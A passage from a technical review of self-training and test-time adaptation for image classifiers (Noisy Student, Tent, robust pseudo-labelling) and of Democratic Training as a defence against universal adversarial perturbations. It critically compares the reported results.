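The first sum covers the labelled images and the second the unlabelled ones, and λ sets the weight of the second. The method also penalises classifiers whose output changes abruptly, since such a classifier could be confident on every image it has seen and still place its decision boundary badly.

They tested the method on artificial data with two overlapping clusters, one per class, in 50 dimensions. Across 75 combinations of overlap and sample size, the average test error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier trained on the labelled points alone and 10.4% when every point had a label. Entropy minimisation thus achieved a little under a fifth of the error reduction that labelling every point would have given. The unlabelled points helped most when the classes overlapped little.

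Grandvalet and Bengio then violated the assumption by drawing the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. The method did no harm because they chose λ by cross-validation, testing each setting on labelled points held out of training, and the chosen values were near zero. A deployed model that receives only unlabelled images lacks this safeguard because cross-validation needs labels.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used a simpler procedure. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes it as the first application of pseudo-labelling to deep learning for vision. At every weight update, the network labels each unlabelled image with its own top class and trains on that label as if it were true. The unlabelled images have no weight in the loss at first, and their weight increases gradually so that early mistakes do less damage. With 600 labelled MNIST digits and the rest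 of the training set unlabelled, pseudo-labels cut test error from 8.6% to 5.0%. With 3,000 labelled digits, error fell from 3.7% to 2.8%.

Lee calls the method equivalent in effect to entropy minimisation. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-label is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the entropy is (−0.31, 0.16, 0.15), so minimising either loss raises the top score and lowers the others. The equivalence is only approximate, because the two losses treat uncertain images very differently.

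### Noisy Student

Self-training had already raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 81.2% when Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, set a record of 88.4% with a larger network and a method called Noisy Student. It has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on labelled images.
2. Run the teacher on unaltered, unlabelled images and record its predicted probabilities.
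3. Train a second network, the student, on both sets of images while adding noise. The student is at least as large as the teacher.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

The noise keeps the gradient from vanishing, because the student has to reproduce the teacher's answer from a randomly distorted image. Training also switches off some of the student's units and skips some of its layers. With the mid-sized network EfficientNet-B5 and 130 million unlabelled images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1% with the noise and only to 84.3% without it.

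Confidence plays a modest role in this method. Xie and colleagues started with 300 million web images, discarded those whose top class had a probability below 0.3, and kept at most the 130,000 most confident images per class. They reasoned that low-confidence images usually show something outside ImageNet's classes. The 0.3 threshold is low, so it serves more to remove irrelevant images than to ensure correct labels.

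After three rounds, the largest network, EfficientNet-L2, had improved on every test compared with the same architecture trained on labelled images alone:

| Test | Labelled images only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |

The gains on the shifted images are much larger than the gain on ordinary ones. The number of extra images may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. A ResNeXt network trained on 3.5 billion images with user-supplied tags scored only 61.0% on ImageNet-A and had a mean corruption error of 45.7 on ImageNet-C, though its architecture also differs. Some of the distortions used as noise, such as changes in brightness and contrast, overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but there is no such overlap with ImageNet-A.

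Robustness to attacks improved too, but much less against a strong attack than a weak one. Accuracy under one-step FGSM rose by 11 points at a perturbation bound of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and by more at larger bounds. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with a bound of 16 rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%.

Repairing an existing classifier with Noisy Student also takes a lot of compute. The largest model took six days to train on a cluster with 2,048 processor cores, and Xie and colleagues found that starting the student from the teacher's weights was sometimes worse than starting from scratch. The results are good evidence for the training signal, but the method isn't fine-tuning in the usual sense.

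### Tent

Tent, by contrast, changes less than 1% of a network's weights and does so while the network is in use. It relies on normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. For each channel (one of the feature maps inside the network), such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ)/σ + β

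A network normally stores μ and σ from its training images. Fog changes the typical values in each channel, and the stored figures no longer fit. Tent handles each batch of incoming images as follows:

1. Discard the stored μ and σ and compute new ones from the batch.
2. Predict a class for each image.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
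4. Adjust γ and β to lower the entropy, and use the new values on the next batch.

Wang and colleagues update only γ and β because the other weights are all that remains of the original training data. When they updated every weight on the corrupted images, the network never did better than it had without adaptation. The method also needs batches, because a single image has a trivial solution in which all the probability goes to the class already ranked highest. Sharing γ and β across many images makes that solution harder to reach.

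They compared Tent with simpler forms of adaptation at the highest level of corruption:

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New μ and σ only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Confident pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from recomputing the normalisation statistics μ and σ, which requires no training and doesn't use the model's confidence. Entropy minimisation accounts for 3 of the 26.5 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and about 5 of the 30 on CIFAR-100-C. It helped more on ImageNet-C, where it cut a ResNet-50's average error from 49.9% with recomputed statistics to 44.0%.

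Among earlier methods that used no extra images, the best on that benchmark trained the network on adversarially chosen noise and had an error of 50.2%. Tent did better on every type of corruption except noise. The comparison favours Tent in one respect, because Tent adapts to the corrupted images, whereas the other network was tested on them without any prior exposure.

Wang and colleagues compared the adapted network's internal features with those of a network fine-tuned on the same corrupted images with true labels. Tent moved the features towards those of the fine-tuned network and away from those of clean images, which suggests that it does more than undo the corruption. However, confidence and correctness were only loosely linked. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was 0.22.

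Tent didn't help on every shift. For a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also didn't improve results on ImageNet-V2, the replication of ImageNet's test set. One plausible reason is that the new photographs were collected by the same process as ImageNet's and have no common distortion, so a single adjustment to each channel has little to correct.

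### Robust pseudo-labelling

Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and cross-entropy amplifies their effect. Its gradient on the labelled class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. A wrong label with p = 0.05 therefore produces a gradient of size 0.95, more than nine times the 0.1 produced by a correct label with p = 0.9. This focus on difficult images is useful when the labels are correct, but it makes the network fit the errors when they are wrong.

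Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss with an adjustable q between 0 and 1:

L_q = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches zero, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The loss can never exceed 1/q, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so the pull becomes p^q(1 − p). With q = 0.8, the right label's pull in the example above is still about 0.09, while the wrong label's drops from 0.95 to about 0.09.

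Setting q = 1 gives the most protection but makes learning very slow. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, a network trained with mean absolute error peaked at 38.3% accuracy over 2,000 epochs. The same network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore recommend a value between 0 and 1.

Robust pseudo-labelling combines this loss with pseudo-labels that the network renews after every weight update. The label is then always the network's current top class, and p is simply its confidence. The table gives the size of the pull on the top class's score for ten classes, with the remaining probability shared equally among the other nine:

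| Confidence | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.8 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With cross-entropy, the least confident predictions have the most influence, so developers usually discard pseudo-labels below a confidence threshold. The generalised loss and entropy both work like a soft threshold, but this limits the influence of wrong labels only if the network predicts them with less confidence than correct ones. The generalised loss gives a wrong label predicted with 98% confidence almost the same weight as cross-entropy does, and nothing in the loss pushes the network towards the right class.

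### The self-learning study

The most thorough early test of these methods is by Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, later retitled *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. Their term "self-learning" covers both pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation. They took networks that other researchers had trained, adapted them to unlabelled test images, and measured the error on those images. The networks ranged from a plain ResNet-50 to the EfficientNet-L2 that Xie and colleagues had trained with Noisy Student.

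Learning rates and the number of epochs matter a great deal because both methods eventually collapse if adaptation runs too long. Although adaptation uses no labels, Rusak and colleagues used labels to choose these settings. They tuned on four corruptions outside the main ImageNet-C test, including spatter and Gaussian blur, and reused the settings on the other large datasets. For the small networks, they used the equivalent held-out corruptions of CIFAR-10.

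The table gives mCE for ImageNet-C and the percentage of images misclassified for the other tests:

| Network | Test | Before | Robust pseudo-labels | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-50 with strong augmentation | ImageNet-C | 53.6 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion tagged images | ImageNet-C | 51.7 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | ImageNet-C | 28.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
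| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | ImageNet-R | 23.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | ImageNet-A | 16.5% | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-2 with AugMix | CIFAR10-C | 11.2% | 9.0% | 8.5% |

The results for the EfficientNet-L2 and the small Wide ResNet were records at the time. An mCE of 22.0 corresponds to an ordinary error rate of 17.1%. Robust pseudo-labelling beat entropy minimisation on almost every ImageNet-scale test, usually by about one point on ImageNet-C and two on ImageNet-R. Entropy minimisation did better on CIFAR-10 and other small datasets, so the 8.5% on CIFAR10-C comes from that method.

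Adaptation also helped networks that strong augmentation or huge training sets had already made more robust, but it helped them less. In the table for the large networks, the smallest gain is on ImageNet-A, whose pictures are difficult for many unrelated reasons. For the plain ResNet-50, recomputing the normalisation statistics alone would have lowered the mCE to 62.2, so training on the model's own predictions accounts for 11.7 points of the 26.2-point reduction.

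Rusak and colleagues also changed one ingredient at a time, mostly with a ResNet-50 on the four held-out corruptions, where its mCE without adaptation was 69.5:

- **Loss and threshold.** Soft labels, which keep the teacher's full probabilities, gave 60.1. Hard labels gave 53.8, or 51.9 after discarding those with confidence below 0.5. The robust loss gave 49.7 with no threshold, and a threshold of 0.9 worsened it to 51.8. It made better use of the uncertain images than throwing them away did.
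- **Renewing the labels.** Keeping the original teacher throughout gave 54.0, new labels after each epoch 49.7, and new labels after each update 49.2.
- **Which weights to change.** Adapting only the scales and shifts gave 48.9, compared with 51.5 for all weights and 60.2 for the last layer. A vision transformer, an architecture without convolutions, showed the opposite pattern. Its mCE on the main test fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when only such layers changed and to 43.5 when every weight did.

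The type of normalisation mattered too. Batch normalisation computes μ and σ across many images, while group normalisation computes them within each image. Entropy minimisation cut the CIFAR10-C error of a small network with batch normalisation from 25.8% to 13.1%. With group normalisation, the same network began at 18.6% and reached only 18.0%. Entropy minimisation may therefore depend on batch normalisation, a common component of convolutional networks, rather than work on such networks in general.

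After a ResNet-50 adapted to the most severe corruptions with robust pseudo-labels, its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 69.8% instead of 74.2%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.3% to 10.6% on ImageNet-C. One would expect this increase from training that rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

Rusak and colleagues assembled ImageNet-D, which sorts pictures of familiar classes by style, to test a wider range of shifts. Adaptation reduced the Noisy Student network's error from 45.0% to 37.9% on clip art and from 56.4% to 51.5% on sketches, but raised it from 77.9% to 94.3% on infographics. The researchers suggest that when a network starts with so many errors, its pseudo-labels are too poor to help. That can't be the whole explanation, since the plain ResNet-50 started at 89.6% on infographics and improved to 85.1%. Adaptation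 also failed on two real-world datasets that mix several kinds of shift, but worked on medical images from a new hospital. The method seems to suit shifts that affect all the images in a similar way.

Later work focused on choosing which predictions to trust. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which updates the network only on images whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR, which looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy. EATA's mCE for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C is 51.2, between the scores of Rusak and colleagues' two methods. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists many more methods derived from Tent and still identifies error accumulation during adaptation as a weakness.

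The records come from an earlier generation of networks. *LAION-C* found that ImageNet-C no longer separates recent models well, so the 2021 figures are useful mainly as before-and-after measurements on particular networks.

### When self-training provably helps

The experiments do not explain why training on imperfect labels can produce a better model than the one that made them. Two theoretical results give conditions under which it does.

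Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied shifts that happen in small steps. They trained a classifier to predict gender from portraits of American high-school students taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years and 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them only to 77%. Self-training on the intervening years in order, with new pseudo-labels at each stage, raised it to 84%. The pictures changed little from one stage to the next, so most of the pseudo-labels were right.

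Their theorem covers linear classifiers for two classes. Let ρ be the furthest any example moves in one step, and 1/R the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its boundary. If ρ is smaller than the margin, the loss after one step is at most

2/(1 − ρR) × (loss before the step) + α* + a sampling error

Here α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. If each step moves the examples by half the margin, the multiplier is 4. After three steps the bound is at least 64 times the original loss, so it is informative only if the first classifier was very accurate. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially. The proof of the bound assumes that the proportions of the two classes stay the same.

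Even with unlimited data, the proof requires regularisation, in this case a limit on the size of the weights. Without it, a classifier can fit its own labels better by scaling up its weights, which increases its confidence but changes none of its predictions. Removing regularisation cut final accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotating digits. The proof also uses a loss with an upper limit so that a few badly labelled examples can't dominate. Generalised cross-entropy is used for the same reason.

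Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, drop the restriction to linear models and make the cluster assumption precise. They call two images neighbours if some allowed alteration of one coincides with some allowed alteration of the other. The alterations can be small perturbations, ordinary augmentations such as cropping, or both. They then make two assumptions:

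- **Expansion.** Within each class, any small enough set of images has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable as the set itself.
- **Separation.** An allowed alteration changes the true class of at most a small fraction μ of images.

They also require c to exceed 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of the images in every class. The new classifier then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and the share of images on which some allowed alteration changes its prediction. Its error is at most

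2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If c = 6, μ = 0.1% and 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the bound is about 4.2%, so self-training removes more than half of the errors.

The argument is simplest for a classifier that always gives neighbours the same class. Suppose it repeats the pseudo-labels' mistakes on many images. By expansion, those images have an even larger set of neighbours whose pseudo-labels are right, and the classifier must get these neighbours wrong too. It then disagrees with the pseudo-labels on more images than a classifier that corrected the mistakes would, so minimising disagreement favours correcting them.

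Nobody can check expansion directly on photographs, because it concerns all possible images of a class, and the examples in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. This makes the assumption plausible for generated images. An initial error below one third is sufficient but evidently not necessary, since the ResNet-50 began with 63.8% error on ImageNet-R and still gained almost ten points.

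The theorem relies on consistency under the worst allowed alteration, which Wei and colleagues equate with consistency on adversarial examples, rather than on confidence. It allows wrong pseudo-labels as long as they are in the minority and have correctly labelled neighbours. The second term of TRADES also encourages this consistency, and Noisy Student's random distortions encourage a weaker form of it. This theoretical case for learning from a model's own labels therefore includes an adversarial component, which robust self-training implements.

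## The case for inputs altered to make the model more certain

In 2025, Sun and colleagues proposed altering training images to make the network more certain while keeping the true labels, unlike self-training, which takes its labels from the network itself. Their method, Democratic Training, changes each image until a few neurons dominate a deep layer, then fine-tunes the network to classify the altered image correctly.

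The method defends against universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), single patterns that make a classifier fail on most images. Sun and colleagues assume a developer using a network that somebody else trained. The developer can inspect and change the weights but has only a small set of labelled images and does not want to alter the architecture. The attacker also knows the architecture and weights. Most of the experiments use targeted UAPs, which push images of every class towards one class the attacker has chosen.

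### Universal perturbations and layer entropy

Sun and colleagues began by measuring what a UAP does inside a network. They applied the entropy formula to a hidden layer by treating its neurons as though they were classes. For a layer l with input x, weights W, biases b and activation function σ, the calculation is

χ = σ(Wx + b)

p = softmax(χ)

H_l = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here χ contains one activation per neuron, and p turns these activations into shares that sum to one. A layer of four neurons with activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the maximum entropy for its size, 1.39 nats. If the first activation rises to 4, softmax gives that neuron 87% of the total and the entropy falls to 0.53 nats.

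Sun and colleagues then made targeted UAPs for several networks with DF-UAP, an attack from 2020. They fed each network a set of clean images, the same images with the UAP added, and the UAP alone, and compared the entropy at six depths. In a ResNet-50, the clean and perturbed images had similar entropies in the early layers and overlapping ones in the middle. In the deepest layers, the perturbed images had much lower entropy than the clean ones, close to that of the UAP alone. They conclude that the UAP contains strong features that dominate those of the photograph and lead the network to the target class.

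ResNet-50's last pooling layer has 2,048 values, so its entropy cannot exceed 7.62 nats. On clean images the entropy was about 7.1, equivalent to an even spread over about 1,200 neurons. On images with a UAP it was about 5.6, equivalent to an even spread over about 280.

The entropy measure may explain part of the contrast between early and late layers. The middle layers of a ResNet-50 have hundreds of thousands of activations, and softmax over so many modest values is almost uniform whatever the image shows. At the end of the third stage, for example, the maximum entropy is 12.90 nats, and the measured values are very close to it. A UAP could therefore change those features considerably while barely changing the entropy.

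### The sample generator

Democratic Training tries to reproduce this drop in entropy without making UAPs. Its sample generator is the PGD loop with a different objective and no random start. Each round moves every pixel value by a quarter of the bound in the direction that lowers the entropy of one deep layer, usually the last pooling or dense layer. With a bound of 10/255, each step is 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. The generator doesn't need the true label or the attacker's target class.

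The label comes in when the network learns from the result. If x is the clean image, x_low the low-entropy version and y the true label, the loss is

α · L(x_low, y) + (1 − α) · L(x, y)

Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the low-entropy image. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, and with α = 0.5 the total is 0.65, nearly all of it from the low-entropy image. After each update, the generator uses the new weights to make the next batch of low-entropy images.

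Sun and colleagues reason that a network can lower this loss only by learning to ignore the few features that dominate the altered images and to use many others, hence the name "democratic". The amount of computation depends on the number of images, epochs and rounds, but not on the number of classes. This is an advantage on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, over defences that compute a separate UAP for each possible target class.

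### Results on seven networks

Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven convolutional networks and five datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) and ASL Alphabet (hand signs). They fine-tuned on at most 5% of each training set and made eight targeted UAPs per network with DF-UAP. The table gives attack success (images pushed into the target class) and adversarial accuracy (perturbed images still classified correctly).

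| Network and dataset | Attack success: before / after | Adversarial accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% / 0.2% | 13.4% / 61.7% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% / 7.7% | 6.7% / 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% / 0.4% | 19.5% / 54.9% |
| MobileNet, ASL Alphabet | 99.7% / 0.4% | 3.5% / 89.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% / 1.8% | 5.9% / 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 78.4% / 4.8% | 23.6% / 78.6% |
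| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 3.1% | 15.4% / 86.0% |

They report that, on average, attack success fell from 79.4% to 2.8% and adversarial accuracy rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. (The seven attack success rates after training average 2.6%, but the difference is too small to matter.) Clean accuracy fell by about two points. Fine-tuning each network took an average of 19 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

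The attack success rate overstates how complete the repair is. After the repair, VGG-19 assigns only 7.7% of perturbed images to the attacker's class, but it classifies just 43.1% of perturbed images correctly, compared with about 66% of clean images. It assigns many of the remaining perturbed images to a different wrong class.

Four other attacks gave similar results on the first six networks. The attack sPGD builds a UAP with PGD steps, while GAP trains a second network to generate one. LaVAN covers 2% of the image with a visible patch instead of changing every pixel slightly. SGA combines gradients to help the search escape poor solutions.

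| Attack | Attack success: before / after | Adversarial accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD | 49.7% / 0.9% | 27.3% / 73.4% |
| LaVAN | 60.1% / 1.4% | 23.2% / 68.5% |
| GAP | 63.2% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 71.3% |
| SGA | 79.0% / 2.9% | 11.9% / 66.2% |

The LaVAN result is the most informative of these because a small visible patch is quite unlike the faint changes in the training images. The repair also gave some protection against perturbations larger than its own bound. Sun and colleagues repaired the ImageNet ResNet-50 with a bound of 10/255 and tested it with UAPs at 15/255. Attack success fell from 91.3% to 11.5%, although adversarial accuracy reached only 36.4%.

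Untargeted UAPs, which only have to change the prediction, were harder to stop. Their success rate on the first six networks fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but it was still 55.9% for VGG-19. Sun and colleagues think this is because untargeted patterns affect entropy differently. In VGG-19, the deep-layer entropies of clean images overlapped with those of images with an untargeted UAP.

### New patterns for the repaired networks

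In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues made the UAPs for the original networks, then tested the repaired networks on images with those same patterns added. Their threat model allows an attacker to have the repaired weights, and such an attacker would make new patterns for the repaired networks.

New DF-UAP patterns, made with the same targets and settings, had an average attack success rate of 23.6% on six repaired networks, with average adversarial accuracy at 48.6%. Success rates varied widely between networks, with 5.8% for GoogLeNet, 11.5% for the ImageNet ResNet-50, 36.9% for the EuroSAT ResNet-50 and 40.9% for ShuffleNetV2. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, new sPGD patterns reached 16.5% and new GAP patterns only 1.1%.

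Sun and colleagues describe the 23.6% success rate as very low. It is far below the rate on the original networks, so the training did more than disable a particular set of patterns. But it is also about nine times the 2.6% that the old patterns achieved on those six networks, and it is the better estimate of the success rate a developer would face.

### The comparison with adversarial fine-tuning

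Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on adversarial examples, using the same number of clean images and attack iterations as in Democratic Training, so the two kinds of input can be compared directly.

They tried both untargeted PGD examples, which raise the loss, and targeted ones, which push each image towards the class that the attacker would later use. Giving the defender this knowledge is unrealistic and favours adversarial training. In a third version, they made ten UAPs for the known target in advance and added one at random to half of the training images. They also ran TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output when the input is perturbed within the bound.

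These results are averages over six networks, while the headline figures for Democratic Training cover seven. The first row below therefore averages its results on the first six:

| Fine-tuned on | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-entropy inputs | 66.5% | 2.6% | about −2 points |
| Targeted PGD examples | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Untargeted PGD examples | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
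| Ten known UAPs | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0 |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

Fine-tuning on low-entropy inputs worked better than fine-tuning on either kind of PGD example on every measure. It also stopped far more attacks than fine-tuning on the known UAPs, presumably because the latter made the networks resistant to those ten patterns rather than to UAPs in general.

TRADES appears more robust than Democratic Training but loses 11 points of clean accuracy, and its reported figures are inconsistent. The six original networks average 80.8% on clean images, so losing 11 points would leave about 70%, yet the reported accuracy on perturbed images is 81.6%. A pattern designed to cause errors should not make a network 12 points more accurate, so the TRADES row may come from different networks or test images than the rest of the table. The ranking is consistent with the usual trade-off between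 clean and robust accuracy, but the size of TRADES's lead is uncertain.

The PGD results also need care, because equal numbers of images and iterations do not make the tasks equally hard. A PGD example is specific to one image and one set of weights, and a network needs a lot of data to resist such examples in general. Caltech101 has about 9,000 pictures in 101 classes, so 5% of them is at most 450, or four or five per class. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that fine-tuning an ordinary network on full-strength adversarial examples can stop it from learning, even with bounds smaller than 10/255. Sun and colleagues do not mention gradually increasing the bound in their PGD runs or including the clean-image term that Democratic Training has. If they left that term out, its absence could account for part of the lost clean accuracy.

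Earlier work gives another reason to suspect that PGD training did unusually badly here. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations with Shared Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training prevents universal perturbations more effectively than per-image ones, so it should do well on a test that consists only of universal perturbations.

For a developer with a few hundred images and half an hour, low-entropy inputs are the better choice if UAPs are the only concern. The comparison is much weaker evidence about which input is better with more data and a well-chosen training schedule. Sun and colleagues also report results against newly made UAPs only for Democratic Training, so we don't know how the methods rank against an attacker who adapts to each repaired network.

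### Other defences against universal perturbations

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with four other defences. Selective feature regeneration inserts extra layers that rebuild the features UAPs damage most. It held attack success to 1.1%, slightly below Democratic Training's rate, but its adversarial accuracy was only 46.8%. Two methods that shrink unusually large feature vectors left attack success at 55.9% and 62.3%. Both are meant to stop adversarial patches, so testing them on patterns that cover the whole image may be unfair.

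DensePure cleans each incoming image several times with random noise and takes a majority vote over the predictions. It reached 80.2% adversarial accuracy with 1.0% attack success and lost 12.1 points of clean accuracy. These figures have the same inconsistency as those for TRADES. DensePure also slows every prediction, whereas fine-tuning adds no computation once it is finished.

One of Sun and colleagues' main arguments for Democratic Training is its speed. Selective feature regeneration needs 25 real UAPs, and by their measurement each takes more than 40 minutes to generate with the original 2016 method, or about 17 hours in total. Democratic Training repairs the same network within 10 minutes. However, *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that generates UAPs 13 times as fast as the standard method and cuts the accuracy of various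 ImageNet networks to below 20%. If that speed-up applied here, generating the 25 UAPs would take less than an hour and a half.

Shafahi and colleagues use this faster attack for training, so that the pattern changes along with the network. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, use separate patterns for different classes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a further refinement, based on the observation that a pattern meant for all classes perturbs each image more than necessary. This method makes patterns for individual classes and saves time by running the attack and the weight updates in parallel. According to the survey, it stops more UAPs than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with less computation.

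Methods that update universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) as the network changes are the closest alternatives to Democratic Training, which also renews its training inputs. Sun and colleagues cite several of these methods but compare Democratic Training only with fine-tuning on ten fixed UAPs. Their experiments therefore do not show whether low-entropy inputs work better than inputs perturbed with up-to-date UAPs.

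### Why low-entropy inputs might help

Sun and colleagues explain their result by saying that adversarial training guides adversarial examples to the right class, while Democratic Training guides low-entropy samples there. This describes how the methods differ but doesn't explain why the difference should matter. The gradients suggest a better explanation and also show why it matters which layer's entropy the generator lowers.

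Consider first a generator that lowers the entropy of the final output. The gradient of the entropy with respect to score i is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), H is 0.80, and a step that lowers the entropy changes the scores in the direction

(+0.31, −0.16, −0.15)

Adding these amounts to the scores moves the probabilities to about (0.79, 0.14, 0.07). The loss falls from 0.36 to 0.24 if class 1 is the true class, but rises from 1.61 to 1.96 if class 2 is.

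A trained network classifies most of its training images correctly, so altering them to make the network more certain would mostly produce collaborative examples. These already have a low loss, so training on them would change little.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) study this kind of alteration as an attack in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. Their over-confidence attack raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, so that a system that refers uncertain cases to a person accepts the altered images automatically. They point out that entropy is highest near a decision boundary, so lowering it moves an image away from the boundary. An adversarial example has to cross that boundary. Training on inputs altered to lower output entropy would therefore give a network few examples from the region where attacks succeed.

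Democratic Training lowers the entropy of a hidden layer, which can change the network's prediction and make it less confident. For example, a hidden layer might have two neurons with activations 1.0 and 1.2. The final layer multiplies the first by 3 to get the score for class 1, and the second by 2 to get the score for class 2. The scores are 3.0 and 2.4, so the network predicts class 1 with confidence 0.65. The generator lowers the hidden layer's entropy by increasing the larger activation and reducing the smaller one, which might give 0.8 and 1.4. The scores become 2.4 and 2.8, so the network predicts class 2 with confidence 0.60.

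| | Original image | Low-entropy image |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.4 |
| Hidden-layer entropy | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 2 |
| Output entropy | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Loss if class 1 is true | 0.44 | 0.91 |

The hidden layer has become more "certain", but the output has become less so, and a prediction that was correct is now wrong. Training on this image with its true label is effectively adversarial training, because the altered image raises the loss and the weight update lowers it again, although the inner objective differs from the usual one.

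One could easily measure how often this happens in real networks by recording the loss and accuracy on low-entropy inputs before fine-tuning, but Sun and colleagues report neither. Their results make it likely that many of the inputs do raise the loss, because inputs the network already classified confidently and correctly would have barely changed the weights.

Perhaps any further training would disable UAPs made for the original weights. A run on clean images alone, with α = 0, would test this, but the paper doesn't report one. The PGD runs also changed the weights and still left many of the attacks working, so changing the weights is probably not enough by itself. Newly made patterns also succeeded less often, which suggests a real gain in robustness.

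One of their own experiments casts doubt on the idea that UAPs work by lowering entropy. They added a term to DF-UAP that controls the layer entropy and varied its weight. On the original ImageNet ResNet-50, one of the resulting patterns had an entropy of 7.07, almost the same as the 7.1 of clean images, and still succeeded 75.9% of the time. The unmodified attack had an entropy of 5.62 and a success rate of 76.4%. So a targeted UAP can succeed without low entropy, although the two often occur together.

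After the repair, the patterns with normal entropy succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker who knows about the defence cannot get round it. However, the unmodified attack also succeeded only 0.1% of the time in this experiment, compared with 11.5% when they made new patterns for the same repaired network. They evidently made the patterns in this experiment for the original network, so they did not test an attacker who both keeps the entropy normal and makes patterns for the repaired network. The experiment does show that Democratic Training also protects against UAPs without the entropy signature that inspired it, which fits the view that it works as a form of adversarial training.

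### Training on less certain inputs

If lowering entropy were what mattered, raising it should do harm. Two methods that train on less certain inputs suggest otherwise.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, look for altered images that maximise

L(x′, y) + β · H(x′) − γ · c(x′, x)

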